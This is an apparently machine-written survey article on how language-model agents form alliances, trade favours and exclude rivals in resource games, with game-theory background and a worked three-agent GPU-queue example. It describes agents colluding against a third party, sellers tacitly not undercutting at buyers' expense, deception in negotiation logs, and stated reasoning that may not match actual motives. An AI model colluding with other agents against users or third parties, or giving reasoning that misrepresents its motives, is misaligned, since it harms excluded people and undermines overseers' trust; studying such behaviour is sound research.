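# Alliances and Reciprocal Favours among Language-Model Agents Competing for Scarce Resources

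## Background: language models as players in games over scarce resources

When language-model agents compete for something scarce, one may help another, the second may return the favour, and the pair may end up shutting out a third. Researchers study these alliances and reciprocal favours by having language models play games. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes a language-model agent when someone gives it the rules and current state of a situation, lets it choose actions in writing, and shows it the results. A resource-allocation game is one in which the players' choices decide who gets how much of something limited, such as cheap computing hours or territory on a map.

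The games are small, but agents already work in settings that resemble them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) points to electricity markets, where language-model agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists financial trading and commerce between agents among the settings for which developers are building such systems. Another setting is shared computing, which *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies in an experiment with three agents and a queue for one machine. The paper notes that when users can change one another's priority, a few of them can keep the cheap hours and leave the rest with unfinished jobs, even if the machine had enough time for everyone. In a market, two sellers that do each other the favour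 of not undercutting gain at the expense of buyers, who have no part in the exchange.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that behaviour such as negotiation or deception usually comes from the model together with its memory, its tools and the setting it acts in, rather than from the model alone. If they are right, the details of how researchers build these games matter a good deal.

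### How a language model plays a game

The model handles only text, so software has to connect it to the game. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) describes the usual cycle. The software turns the state of the game into a readable description, adds the legal moves, and sends both to the model in a prompt (the text the model receives). It then extracts the move and any reasoning from the model's reply, updates the game, and repeats the cycle.

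Prompts tend to have the same structure. *GameWorld* (2026) fixes four parts (rules, role and controls, task, output format) and changes only their content from game to game, so that differences between models do not come from prompt layout. The complete prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) is short. It contains the agent's player number, the round number, the rules and the results of recent rounds. It also includes the chance of another round (99%), the goal of the highest total payoff in the long run, and instructions to reason briefly and then give a move, A0 or A1, in a fixed format.

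A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless the software puts it back into the prompt. An agent's memory in these games is therefore a block of text whose contents the designer chooses. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), it holds the actions and points of earlier rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) separates the choice of whose past actions to record from the choice of whether to give the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the best action would have earned. Full histories soon grow unmanageable, so many designers include only recent rounds. Tewolde and colleagues show each agent the last three, so an agent can hardly repay a favour from four rounds ago.

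When players move at the same time, a coordinating program has to hide each player's choice from the others until all have chosen. Yao and colleagues run each agent in its own session, collect every agent's bid before calculating the shares, and then send the results to the agents.

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a fuller game, a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. On its turn, a player places troops and may then attack a neighbour, negotiate privately with an opponent, or send troops to strengthen an opponent's territory. The prompt contains the rules, the map (with "Unknown" for whatever the player cannot see), the history, the player's remaining tokens and its objective. The history includes the player's own earlier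 reasoning, labelled as hidden from the other players. The model replies with a structured record containing one permitted action, its details and a rationale.

### What the experimenter decides, and what the log contains

Small edits to a prompt can change the game. Yao and colleagues wrote one prompt that set the objective as profit "for THIS round only" and another that set it as total profit over all rounds. In a third, they went much further, explaining that everyone gains if all the bids fall together and advising the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation under that prompt is partly the experimenters' idea, so a reader has to know the wording before crediting the model with it.

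The experimenter also decides who can talk to whom. Huang and colleagues write this as a function C(i, j, t), which equals 1 if agent i may send a message to agent j at time t and 0 otherwise. O'Neill and colleagues allow private conversations of up to eight messages. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion between rounds from GovSim, an existing game about a shared pool, so agents can coordinate only through their moves.

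What an agent can see matters just as much for favours. Yao and colleagues can show an agent either each opponent's bid or only the total. An agent that sees only the total cannot tell which opponent held back, so it doesn't know which one to repay.

Games also differ in their framing, the wording that presents a choice. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. One prompt introduces the players as "teammates working together", while another says they are "competing" and share the pot with "rivals". *Theory of Scene* uses the same numbers in three stories, about fish in a lake, a public pasture and a river that factories share. Some designers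 use neutral wording to reduce the influence of framing. *Super-additive Cooperation* labels the moves "action a" and "action b" to avoid the associations that the words "cooperate" and "defect" carry from training.

Neutral labels are only a partial safeguard. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024) warn that the models' training text may already include the classic games, so a good move could be recall rather than reasoning. They also warn that replies change with the phrasing of the instructions. There are some simple precautions. *Indirect tipping* (2026) asks the model comprehension questions, such as what the highest payoff in a round is, or what a certain player did in a certain round. Huang and colleagues repeat each condition, because the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs, and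 change one factor of the interaction at a time.

Each game produces a log, sometimes a long one, of actions, messages and private reasoning. A single seven-player game in *Agent Island* (2026), where players vote one another out, produced 251 events and about 221,000 characters. The actions are facts of the game, but the messages need interpretation. O'Neill and colleagues have a second model read each conversation and extract the promises, and a program then checks the later moves against them. Private reasoning is the weakest evidence. Tewolde and colleagues have a second model search it for 15 kinds of justification, and O'Neill and colleagues use it to detect deception. Both uses are sensible, since the log contains no better evidence of motive. But the reasoning was written by the same model that made the move, and the reasons it states may not be what produced the move.

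### Payoffs, equilibria and talk

Game theory is the formal study of decisions whose outcomes depend on several players. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason. In the bidding game of Yao and colleagues, each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the resource in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, an agent that bids x against an opponent's bid of y has a payoff of 2x/(x + y) − x. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource, worth 1, and pays 0.5, for a payoff of 0.5.

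A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so that with two players one's gain is the other's loss. Dividing ten free hours of computing between two agents is zero-sum if each agent's payoff is the number of hours it gets above or below an even split. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes these games more interesting for studying alliances. The pool in *Theory of Scene* is an example. It holds up to 100 units, the agents take what they like each round, whatever remains doubles (up to 100), and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. If the agents take 50 units in total from a full pool each round, it always refills. They all gain from preventing a collapse, but each does better with a larger share of the 50.

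A one-shot game happens once, while a repeated game brings the players back. Suppose two agents share a server and each can either hold back or grab. With the payoffs that Turocy and von Stengel give for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this type, the outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

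Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by grabbing, and the same is true for B. In a one-shot game both therefore grab and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had held back. If the game is repeated, B can answer a grab in one round with a grab in the next, and that threat can make holding back worthwhile. Experimenters often leave the end of a repeated game open by setting a probability δ that another round follows. The expected length is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 5 at the 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues use and 100 at the 0.99 in *The Memory Curse*.

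A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In the bidding game with two equal agents, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Both would do better by bidding 0.1, which would leave each with 0.9. But against a bid of 0.1, an agent can raise its bid to about 0.35 and earn about 1.2, so the low bids are not an equilibrium of a single round.

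Backward induction solves a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player does what is best for itself from each move on. For example, if agent A gives up its place in a queue, A loses one hour and B saves three, and B can then give A two hours of its own. At the last move, B already has its three hours and does best by keeping them. A can work this out in advance, so it keeps its place, and both miss a trade that would have left each an hour better off.

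Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, uses the term cheap talk for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and shows that it can help settle which firm enters a market with room for only one. If two agents share a machine that crashes when both use it at once, "I will take the morning" is credible because the speaker would also lose from a collision. "My job is the urgent one" is much less informative if every agent would claim the same. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, conclude more generally that talk can carry information so long as the incentive to lie is not too strong. They add that ignoring talk is always consistent with rational play, though it would be odd between speakers of a common language. Every deal in the territory game of O'Neill and colleagues is cheap talk, since no rule of the game enforces it.

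### Favours, repayments and alliances

A favour is an action that helps another player and brings the giver no immediate gain, whether or not the giver loses anything. One example is sending troops to an opponent in the territory game. A player cannot use these troops on its own land, and they go to waste if it does not use them that turn, so it loses nothing directly by giving them away, although doing so makes a rival stronger.

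A repayment is a favour that a player does because of an earlier favour. A log showing that A helped C and that C later helped A is not enough on its own to identify a repayment, because C might have helped A anyway. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the first favour and see whether the second one changes. Game theorists call it direct reciprocity when a player responds to what another player did to it, and indirect reciprocity when a player helps someone for having treated others well.

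An alliance is two or more players who coordinate to their own advantage, usually without any means of enforcing their agreement. It can form before any favours have been exchanged. In the *Agent Island* game, two players privately agreed before the first vote not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. Agents might also trade favours for a whole game without ever making a plan together. The game-theory term "coalition" is broader and covers any set of players who could act together, whether or not they do. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of parties in a parliament that could together form a majority.

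In animal behaviour, a pattern of help is easily mistaken for an alliance. *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights* simulates primates that have no rule for forming coalitions, yet by one measure they still support one another in fights about as often as real primates do. Two language-model agents that keep helping each other could likewise each be following a separate habit that happens to help the other.

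When a game has only two players, A and B, any agreement between them affects only themselves and is usually just called cooperation. Adding a third player, C, lets A and B form an alliance at C's expense. They can divide the cheap hours between them, or cast two of the three votes to remove C, whereas two players voting against each other would only tie. *Coalitions and Their Negative Consequences*, a study of disputes between customers and service staff, makes the same point about people, arguing that the important step is from two actors to three and that a fourth adds comparatively little. The number of possible pairs still grows with more players, from three among three players to six among four and 21 among the seven players of that *Agent Island* game.

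## What game theory predicts about favours, alliances and the removal of rivals

Two agents, A and B, can gain by shutting out a third, C, but in most of these games no rule makes either of them keep its side of the deal. Much of the relevant game theory is about why they might keep it anyway. With favours, the usual reason is that an agent that cheats would lose future favours. Alliances are less secure, because C can try to offer one of the partners a better deal, and a partner that helps to remove C may then turn on its ally.

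### When returning a favour pays

Suppose A and B take turns having the chance to help each other. A favour lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b, where b is larger than c. Both players value a payoff in the next round at a fraction d of the same payoff now, for example because the next round happens only with probability d. Each player helps until the other refuses once, then never helps again.

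When it is A's turn to give, A can expect to pay c now, receive b next round, pay c again in the round after, and so on:

−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c)(1 + d² + d⁴ + …) = (db − c)/(1 − d²)

If A refuses, it saves c and the exchange ends, so refusing is worth 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if db is at least c, which means d must be at least c/b. In the queue example, giving up a place delays one agent by an hour and saves the other agent three hours, so the threshold is 1/3. With d at 0.8, the exchange is worth about 3.9 hours to the agent whose turn it is to give. With d at 0.2, its value is negative, and the agent does better to keep its place.

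Favours are easier to sustain when agents take strict turns. If a coin toss decides who can help in each round, A might have to give three times in a row before it gets anything back. In each later round, A expects to receive b/2 and give up c/2, so the threshold rises to 2c/(b + c). For the queue, the threshold rises from one third to one half.

The same method works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two agents that always hold back each get 2 per round, for a total of 2/(1 − d). An agent that grabs gets 3 once and then 1 per round, because the other grabs from then on, for a total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if d is one half or more. If d is 0.8, holding back gives a total of 10 and grabbing gives 7.

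Punishment can also be temporary. Under tit for tat, an agent holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent could alternate between grabbing and holding back, collecting 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth 3/(1 − d²), which again beats steady cooperation only if d is below one half.

Cooperation can last when these thresholds are met, but it is not guaranteed. Grabbing in every round is also an equilibrium for two agents, however large d is, because neither gains by being the only one to hold back. The theory is therefore much better for ruling out favours than for predicting them.

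The biologist Robert Trivers made the basic argument in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), without assuming that anyone calculates the benefits. In his example, a drowning man has a 50% chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer has about a 5% chance of dying in the attempt. If the rescued man later saves his rescuer at the same odds, each has swapped a 50% chance of death for about a 10% chance. Natural selection can favour this kind of helping if individuals meet repeatedly and can withhold help from cheats.

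About a decade later, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat won both because it cooperated well with many partners, which gave it the highest total score over many matches. It cannot outscore its opponent in any single match because it never defects first. In a game that only one player can win, an agent that faithfully repays its partner will therefore at best tie with it.

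### Known endings, and doubts about the other player

The argument so far holds only if the agents don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither can punish a grab in that round, so both grab. By backward induction, they also grab in every earlier round. Alternating favours break down in the same way, starting with the agent who has the last turn to give.

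Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the other player can change this. In a simplified version, A thinks there is a chance p that B is a strict reciprocator, which holds back until A grabs and then grabs in every later round. If B is not a reciprocator, it grabs in every round. A can test B by holding back in round one. If B grabs, A loses 1 and grabs from then on. If B holds back, A can keep cooperating and grab only in the last round, which over n rounds earns it n − 1 more than grabbing throughout. The test is worth making if p(n − 1) ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/n. In a ten-round game, a 10% chance is enough.

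A calculating B can exploit this by acting like a reciprocator, since A will keep cooperating for as long as it is fooled. Kreps and colleagues proved that if the possible reciprocator plays tit for tat, there is a limit on the number of rounds in which anyone grabs. The limit depends on how likely B is to be a reciprocator, not on how long the game lasts, so two purely selfish players can cooperate until near the end of a long game.

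This makes evidence from finite games harder to interpret. An agent that holds back for the first nine rounds of a ten-round game may be fair-minded, or it may be protecting a useful reputation. Its behaviour in the last round is better evidence of its motive, because a reputation has no further use there.

### Reputation, and favours that nobody can check

Direct reciprocity relies on the threat that B will stop helping A if A refuses to return a favour. A third player weakens this threat. If A can refuse B and start exchanging favours with C in the next round, A loses very little when B stops helping. The threat becomes effective again if C is less willing to help A because A refused B.

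Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this kind of indirect reciprocity with an image score, a public number that goes up when a player helps someone and down when it refuses. Players help those whose score is high enough. In their analysis, helping can be stable only if the chance of knowing another player's score is greater than c/b. This is the same threshold as in the earlier condition, applied to information about other players instead of to future encounters. For the queue, agents would need to know one another's records in more than a third of their encounters. A defect of the scoring rule is that an agent lowers its own score by refusing to help a cheat, so an agent that cares about its reputation may help the cheat anyway.

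In the economist Markus Möbius's model of favour trading, chances to help arise at random and only the potential giver sees them. If player A does nothing for five rounds, player B cannot tell whether A refused to help or had no chance to. Punishing every quiet spell would destroy a good partnership, but if B never punished, A could keep taking favours without returning any. One solution is for each player to keep count and go on helping until the other owes it a fixed number of favours, then wait for repayment.

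Hopenhayn and Hauser, in *Trading favors*, look for the best equilibrium in this setting and find that the number of future favours a current one earns depends on who has received what so far. Degan, Li and Xie (2024) study a related problem in the laboratory in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, where the giver loses little by doing a favour on some occasions and a lot on others, and only the giver knows which. Helping is efficient only when the loss is small, so a good partner should sometimes refuse.

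An agent that kept this sort of account would sometimes stop helping a partner that had never openly refused its requests, which would look a lot like betrayal in a log.

### Three players and an empty core

Most theories of coalitions avoid these difficulties by assuming that agreements are binding. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) explicitly assumes that once a coalition has signed, it acts as a single rational player and its members never revisit how they divide the gains. According to the paper, a theory without binding agreements would have to explain compliance by the threat of punishment, which is much harder.

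Even binding agreements leave a problem when three players compete. Suppose any two of them can seize a prize of 1 and divide it as they like. An outcome is in the core if no set of players could break away and all do better. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) defines the core more formally as the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates.

In this game the core is empty. A and B have no reason to break away only if their shares add up to at least 1, and the same holds for B and C and for A and C. Adding the three conditions counts each player's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3. The total must then be at least 1.5, which is impossible because there is only 1 to divide.

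Any deal can therefore be undone by a better offer. Suppose A and B agree to take half each. C, who has nothing, can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, so both gain. A now has nothing and can offer C an even split, which raises C's share from 0.4 to 0.5. B then has nothing and can make a new offer in turn. An equal three-way split is no more stable, because any two players could raise their shares from a third to a half by excluding the other.

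The cycle continues until something outside the game stops it, such as a rule that makes the first agreement final, a limit on the number of messages, or a player's reluctance to desert a partner. In experiments with language-model agents, allowing one more round of talks might therefore change who ends up in the alliance.

### Who allies with whom

The core does not predict which pair will form. Sociologists and political scientists have proposed more specific predictions, most of them for players of unequal strength.

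Theodore Caplow argued in 1956 that each player wants to control as many of the others as possible. A player controls a weaker ally, and an alliance controls an outsider that is weaker than the two partners combined. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. B prefers to join C, because it would then control both of the other players, whereas it would control only C if it joined A. C would be the junior partner in either alliance and has no preference, so Caplow predicted that C would ally with either A or B.

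In William Gamson's 1961 theory, players expect each ally to demand a share of the prize in proportion to the strength it contributes, so everyone favours the winning coalition with the smallest total strength. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. B would expect 3/5 of the prize in an alliance with C but only 3/7 with A. C would expect 2/5 with B but only 2/6 with A, so B and C choose each other.

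William Riker (1962) reached a similar conclusion from the size of the prize alone. He expected coalitions just large enough to win, because unneeded members take a share without adding anything. In Shenoy's definition, a winning coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it lose. If three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, all three pairs are minimal, so minimality alone doesn't predict which pair will form.

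Vinacke and Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in 1957 with a board game. Each player moved forward by the number rolled on a die multiplied by the player's strength, and the first to finish won 100 points. At any time, two players could agree how to divide the prize and combine their strengths for the rest of the game. The table gives the counts Shenoy reports from 90 games with each set of strengths.

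| Strengths of A, B, C | Caplow | Gamson | A–B | A–C | B–C | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | any pair | any pair | 33 | 17 | 30 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 2 | B–C | B–C | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | A–B or A–C | A–B or A–C | 24 | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | A–C or B–C | B–C | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | none | not covered | 11 | 10 | 7 | 62 |

(In the two remaining games between equals, all three players joined together.)

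Both theories fit the results fairly well. When A, B and C had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied in 59 of 90 games, which favours Gamson, although A found a partner in 29. Shenoy shows that Caplow's assumptions can produce a similar pattern if all three pairs are equally likely to form at first and B then deserts A for C. B and C would then ally in two thirds of games, and A and C in the other third.

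These results are odd because A's extra strength is worth nothing once alliances are possible. Any pair beats the third player, so a player with strength 4 needs a partner as much as a player with strength 2 does. A purely strategic player would treat the three as equals, but the people in the experiment didn't. They even formed 28 alliances in a game that A was bound to win alone (last row).

Psychologists call the tendency to exclude the strongest player the strength-is-weakness effect. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* reports replicating it in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and links it to an equity norm under which strong players claim more, making them less attractive partners. In a later experiment, *Strength-is-weakness*, Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues (2023) compared strong players who had earned their resources with those who had received them at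 random. Those who had earned them entered coalitions more often. The origin of the resources should not matter if players only calculate their payoffs.

People's behaviour supports Riker's point about size well, at least when they compete for a fixed prize. In *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), 240 people played a voting game in groups of four. One player had 7 or 9 votes and the other three had 4 each, so a majority needed either the strong player and one weak player, or all three weak players. Coalitions with more members than they needed were rare in every version. When players agreed on the coalition and the division of the prize at the same time, the strong player and one weak player formed 86% of winning coalitions if the strong player had 7 votes, and 95% if the strong player had 9.

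Strength was an advantage here, unlike in the board game. This makes sense because the strong player can win with any one of the others, while a weak player needs two partners to win without the strong one. We can infer little from an agent's number of votes without knowing which coalitions they make possible.

An opponent outside the group can also remove the reason to exclude anyone. In *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition* (Vinacke, 1963), 40 groups of three played against one another, two groups at a time, for money. Most groups formed an alliance of all three members in more than half of their games. In the earlier board game, only two of 30 male groups had ever formed one. The outside opponent may not explain the whole difference, because the new games also divided half of the prize by strength, which guaranteed every member of a winning group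 something.

### When an ally can remove you next

In the board game, an alliance was permanent and the loser suffered nothing beyond losing. In many games between language-model agents, the survivors keep playing after removing a rival, and former partners can vote or attack again.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) analysed the removal of rivals in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, any group with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else. The survivors may then do the same among themselves, and those who remain at the end divide the prize in proportion to their strength. All players anticipate these later removals when they choose what to do.

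In a game with three players of strengths 3, 4 and 5, players 3 and 4 together could remove player 5, but player 4 could then remove the weaker player 3. Player 3 foresees this and declines the alliance. Players 3 and 4 each decline an alliance with player 5 for the same reason. No pair forms, and no player alone has a majority of the total strength, so all three survive. Acemoglu and colleagues call a coalition like this group of three self-enforcing, because any part of it strong enough to take over would itself be unsafe afterwards.

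If a player with a strength of 10 joins the game, players 3, 4 and 5 unite to remove it. Their combined strength of 12 is enough, and they know they will be safe from one another once it has gone. Any of them that sided with the 10 instead would have a partner stronger than the coalition's other members combined, which could then remove them.

The weak do not always unite against the strong. If the 5 is replaced with an 8, the strengths are 3, 4, 8 and 10. The first three players could still outvote the 10, but the 8 could then outvote the 3 and 4 together. Under the same rules, the 3, 8 and 10 form a coalition and remove the 4. The two strongest players need a third member to keep them in balance, and they choose the 3 over the 4 because it is strong enough to do this and takes a smaller share.

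The answer changes again when the players are exactly equal in strength. If two of three equal voters remove the third, the survivors have one vote each, so neither can remove the other. Each now has half of the prize instead of a third, and both are safe unless the rules force a final contest.

*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tested the theory on 132 students, who played in groups of three with strengths of 20, 35 and 45. The theory predicts that all three players will survive. That happened in about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones, and more than half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. Players with a strength of 35 made 73% of their proposals to the weakest player alone, and about half of the weakest players accepted an offer of a two-player coalition.

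Those offers were rational because so many weak players accepted them. The player with 35 could expect about $2.84 from a $5 prize by proposing the pair, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three stay. The theory assumes that everyone looks ahead and that everyone knows it, but the best move against opponents who don't look ahead is to exploit them. The same could apply to a capable language-model agent playing against weaker models.

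People do better when the danger is easier to see. In another version of their voting game, Ke and colleagues had players form a coalition first and then divide the prize by a vote that needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes held 7 of the 11 in a coalition with one weak player, so it still needed its partner's consent. A strong player with 9 votes held 9 of 13 and could take the whole prize. Coalitions of the strong player and one weak player remained common, at 89%, when the strong player had 7 votes. They fell to 37% when it had 9, and the three weak players usually joined together instead.

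When players could send messages before forming coalitions, the share of such pairs with a 9-vote player was 35%, practically unchanged. The weak players had good reason to be wary, because 56% of the messages in which these strong players named a division proved untrustworthy. Still, in the version without messages, only 43% of the strong players who could take everything from a partner offered that partner nothing.

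### The three-way duel

In a three-way duel, the players fire one at a time, and a player's strength is its chance of hitting. Suppose A always hits, B hits two times in three, and C hits one time in three. They fire in the order C, B, A until only one survives, and a player may miss on purpose.

When A's turn comes, it should aim at B, since C is the less dangerous opponent to leave standing. B knows this and has to aim at A. C can leave them to it. If C fires into the air, B hits A two times in three, after which C has the first shot in a duel with B and wins it with a probability of 3/7. If B misses, A removes B, and C has one shot at A with a one-third chance. C's overall chance of survival is

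(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%.

C, the worst shot, has the best chance of surviving, at about 40%, compared with 38% for B and 22% for A. If C fired at A instead, its chance would fall to about 31%, because if it hit A, B would shoot at it next.

The result depends on the firing order and each player's accuracy. If A fires first, it removes B and then survives two times in three. But strong players generally have the most to fear from each other, and a weak player gains by staying out of their fight. An agent that passes its turn may therefore be making the best move available, even if it looks passive in the log.

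In a game with a single winner, no alliance can last to the end, but joining one can still be sensible. If three players are equally strong, two of them can raise their chances from a third to a half by removing the other, even if both know that they will fight afterwards. Once the rival is gone, whichever partner strikes first may have the advantage, so each has a reason to strike a little before the other expects it. So Long Sucker, a bargaining game from 1950, forces players to rely on partners although only one can win, and most of the difficulty is in timing the break with a partner.

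### Learning agents before language models

Researchers studied alliances between artificial agents before language models could play games. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with random moves and gradually repeats those that earn more reward. Their agents were not trained on human text, so they could not have picked up norms of fairness from it.

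Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would gain by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to cheat the other or afraid of being cheated. They generated 1,000 random games with three players and two moves, and 54% contained such a dilemma.

Their main example is a game named Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Once all the starting chips have been given or thrown away, the players holding the most chips share a prize of 1. A player loses nothing directly by giving a chip, since it would otherwise have to throw the chip away, but the gift puts a rival ahead.

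If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If A and B exchange gifts, they tie for first place with 1/2 each and C gets nothing. But the player that receives the first gift can give nothing back. Throwing everything away is therefore an equilibrium at every point of the game, and the agents learned to do it. They gave some gifts at random at first but soon stopped.

The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied whatever a particular learner did. That learner soon found that its gifts were returned, and the two reached the two-way tie. So the agents could learn to reciprocate when a partner already did, but they failed to start reciprocating among themselves.

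Contracts enforced by the game solved the problem. In each round, an agent could offer a contract that named a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. The contract became binding if two agents made matching offers. Two agents with access to contracts shut out a third without access. When all three had access, they competed to sign a contract, because only two could share the prize.

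Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent that signed one had six moves to do what it had promised, and lost 1 point of reward if it failed. Agents that behaved at random early in training kept incurring this penalty and learned to avoid contracts altogether, so the researchers had to push them into signing some of the time. The agents first signed useless contracts to throw chips away, and later useful ones to exchange gifts. They again formed two-player alliances, but gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts.

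These experiments are a useful baseline for language-model agents because reward alone did not produce alliances in Gifting, at least with this learning method. If language-model agents form alliances without contracts, they must have something these learners lacked, such as the ability to look ahead, an expectation that others will reciprocate, or a way to talk.

### Predictions to test

If language-model agents choose as these theories assume, experiments should find the following:

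1. Agents do more favours as the chance of another round rises, and few when that chance is below c/b (one third for the queue, with strict turns). In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threshold is one half.
2. When agents know which round is the last, they stop doing costly favours in that round. Cooperation before then is compatible with self-interest, provided that each agent has some doubt about the other's type.
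3. Agents favour those who have helped others only when they can see how those players behaved, and when a good reputation will still be useful.
4. Among three equal agents that can seize a prize in pairs, alliances form easily but change often, as the outsider makes a better offer. Rules that make the first agreement final reduce the changes.
5. When any pair can win and agents expect shares in proportion to strength, the two weaker ones ally and leave out the strongest. Agents that look only at which coalitions can win show no such preference.
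6. Alliances that compete for a fixed prize include no more members than they need in order to win.
7. Where allies can later remove each other, a weak agent refuses a stronger partner that could dominate it. Several weaker agents unite against a dominant one only if they will be safe from each other afterwards.
8. In contests of elimination, strong agents attack each other first and weak agents avoid drawing attention. If only one can win, partners turn on each other around the time that their last common rival falls.
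9. Enforceable contracts increase the number of alliances and the help that partners give each other. Promises that nobody enforces do much less, especially when they come from an agent with the power to break them.

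## Three agents and one cheap computer: an alliance that shut out a rival

In the study now titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which three agents need the same computer, but there is only enough cheap time for two of them to finish. In some trials, the first and third agents in the queue moved each other forward until both had finished, and the second never started. The game is small enough to solve by hand, so we can compare what the agents did with what calculating players would have done.

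### The rules

Agents A, B and C each have a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. They share a single GPU, a type of processor widely used for AI, which runs one stage at a time without interruption. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and the next 24 cost $150 each. Each stage must fit within one price period.

Each agent starts with $180 and cannot borrow. Stage one costs exactly $180 in cheap hours and $900 in expensive ones, and completing it earns the agent $500. Stage two costs $120 in cheap hours but $600 in expensive ones, which is more than an agent has after stage one. In practice, an agent can therefore complete a job only in the first 20 hours.

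The queue starts in the order A, B, C. When an agent completes a stage, it goes to the back and can use an action called a guarantee to move one other agent to the front. Guarantees are free in one version of the game and cost the giver $80 in the other.

After each stage, all three agents see the same update, which shows the queue, the cheap hours left, who has just completed a stage and whether anyone used a guarantee. The rules describe no channel for messages, so an agent that wants help can't ask for it or promise anything in return. Any alliance has to form through the guarantees.

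Huang and colleagues describe the agents as selfish profit maximizers that try to complete both stages while spending as little as possible. But their rules set no payment for stage two, so an agent that cared only about money would stop after stage one and keep its $500. This analysis assumes that each agent values a finished job at more than it costs and otherwise prefers more money.

### Where the 20 hours go

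If nobody uses a guarantee, A runs stage one from hour 0 to hour 6, B from 6 to 12 and C from 12 to 18. The two cheap hours that remain are too few for anyone's stage two. Each agent has $500 and needs $600 to continue, so all three jobs stop half done.

Finishing two jobs takes exactly 20 hours, so two agents can both finish if they use the whole cheap period and the third uses none of it. The table shows how A can do this with either partner.

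| Hours | A and C finish | A and B finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | A runs stage one, then moves C ahead of B | A runs stage one; B is already next |
| 6–12 | C runs stage one, then moves A ahead of B | B runs stage one, then moves A ahead of C |
| 12–16 | A runs stage two, then moves C ahead of B | A runs stage two, then moves B ahead of C |
| 16–20 | C runs stage two | B runs stage two |

Both plans finish the same number of jobs. The alliance with C needs three guarantees, while the alliance with B needs only two, because B is next in line anyway.

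B and C cannot form a pair that leaves A out, because A has always used the first six hours by the time anyone makes a decision. Whichever agent runs second then goes to the back of the queue and can't run its stage two until another agent has run a stage. If the third agent runs next, only two cheap hours remain. The next agent therefore has to be A, which finishes before its partner.

Every successful pair in this game includes player A, unlike in the game where any two of three players can seize a prize. B and C compete to be A's partner, and neither can offer A money because the rules include no payments between agents.

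A also has the safer side of the exchange, because its partner has to help it at hour 12, when A still needs four hours. At hour 16, A has everything it wanted and its partner is still waiting.

### Can C get past B?

How much C has to trust A depends on whether the software lets an agent go past one that cannot start. At hour 16 of the A–C plan, B is at the front of the queue but cannot start, because it has six hours of work and only four cheap hours remain. C can finish without more help if the software lets it go past B, but otherwise it needs one last guarantee from A.

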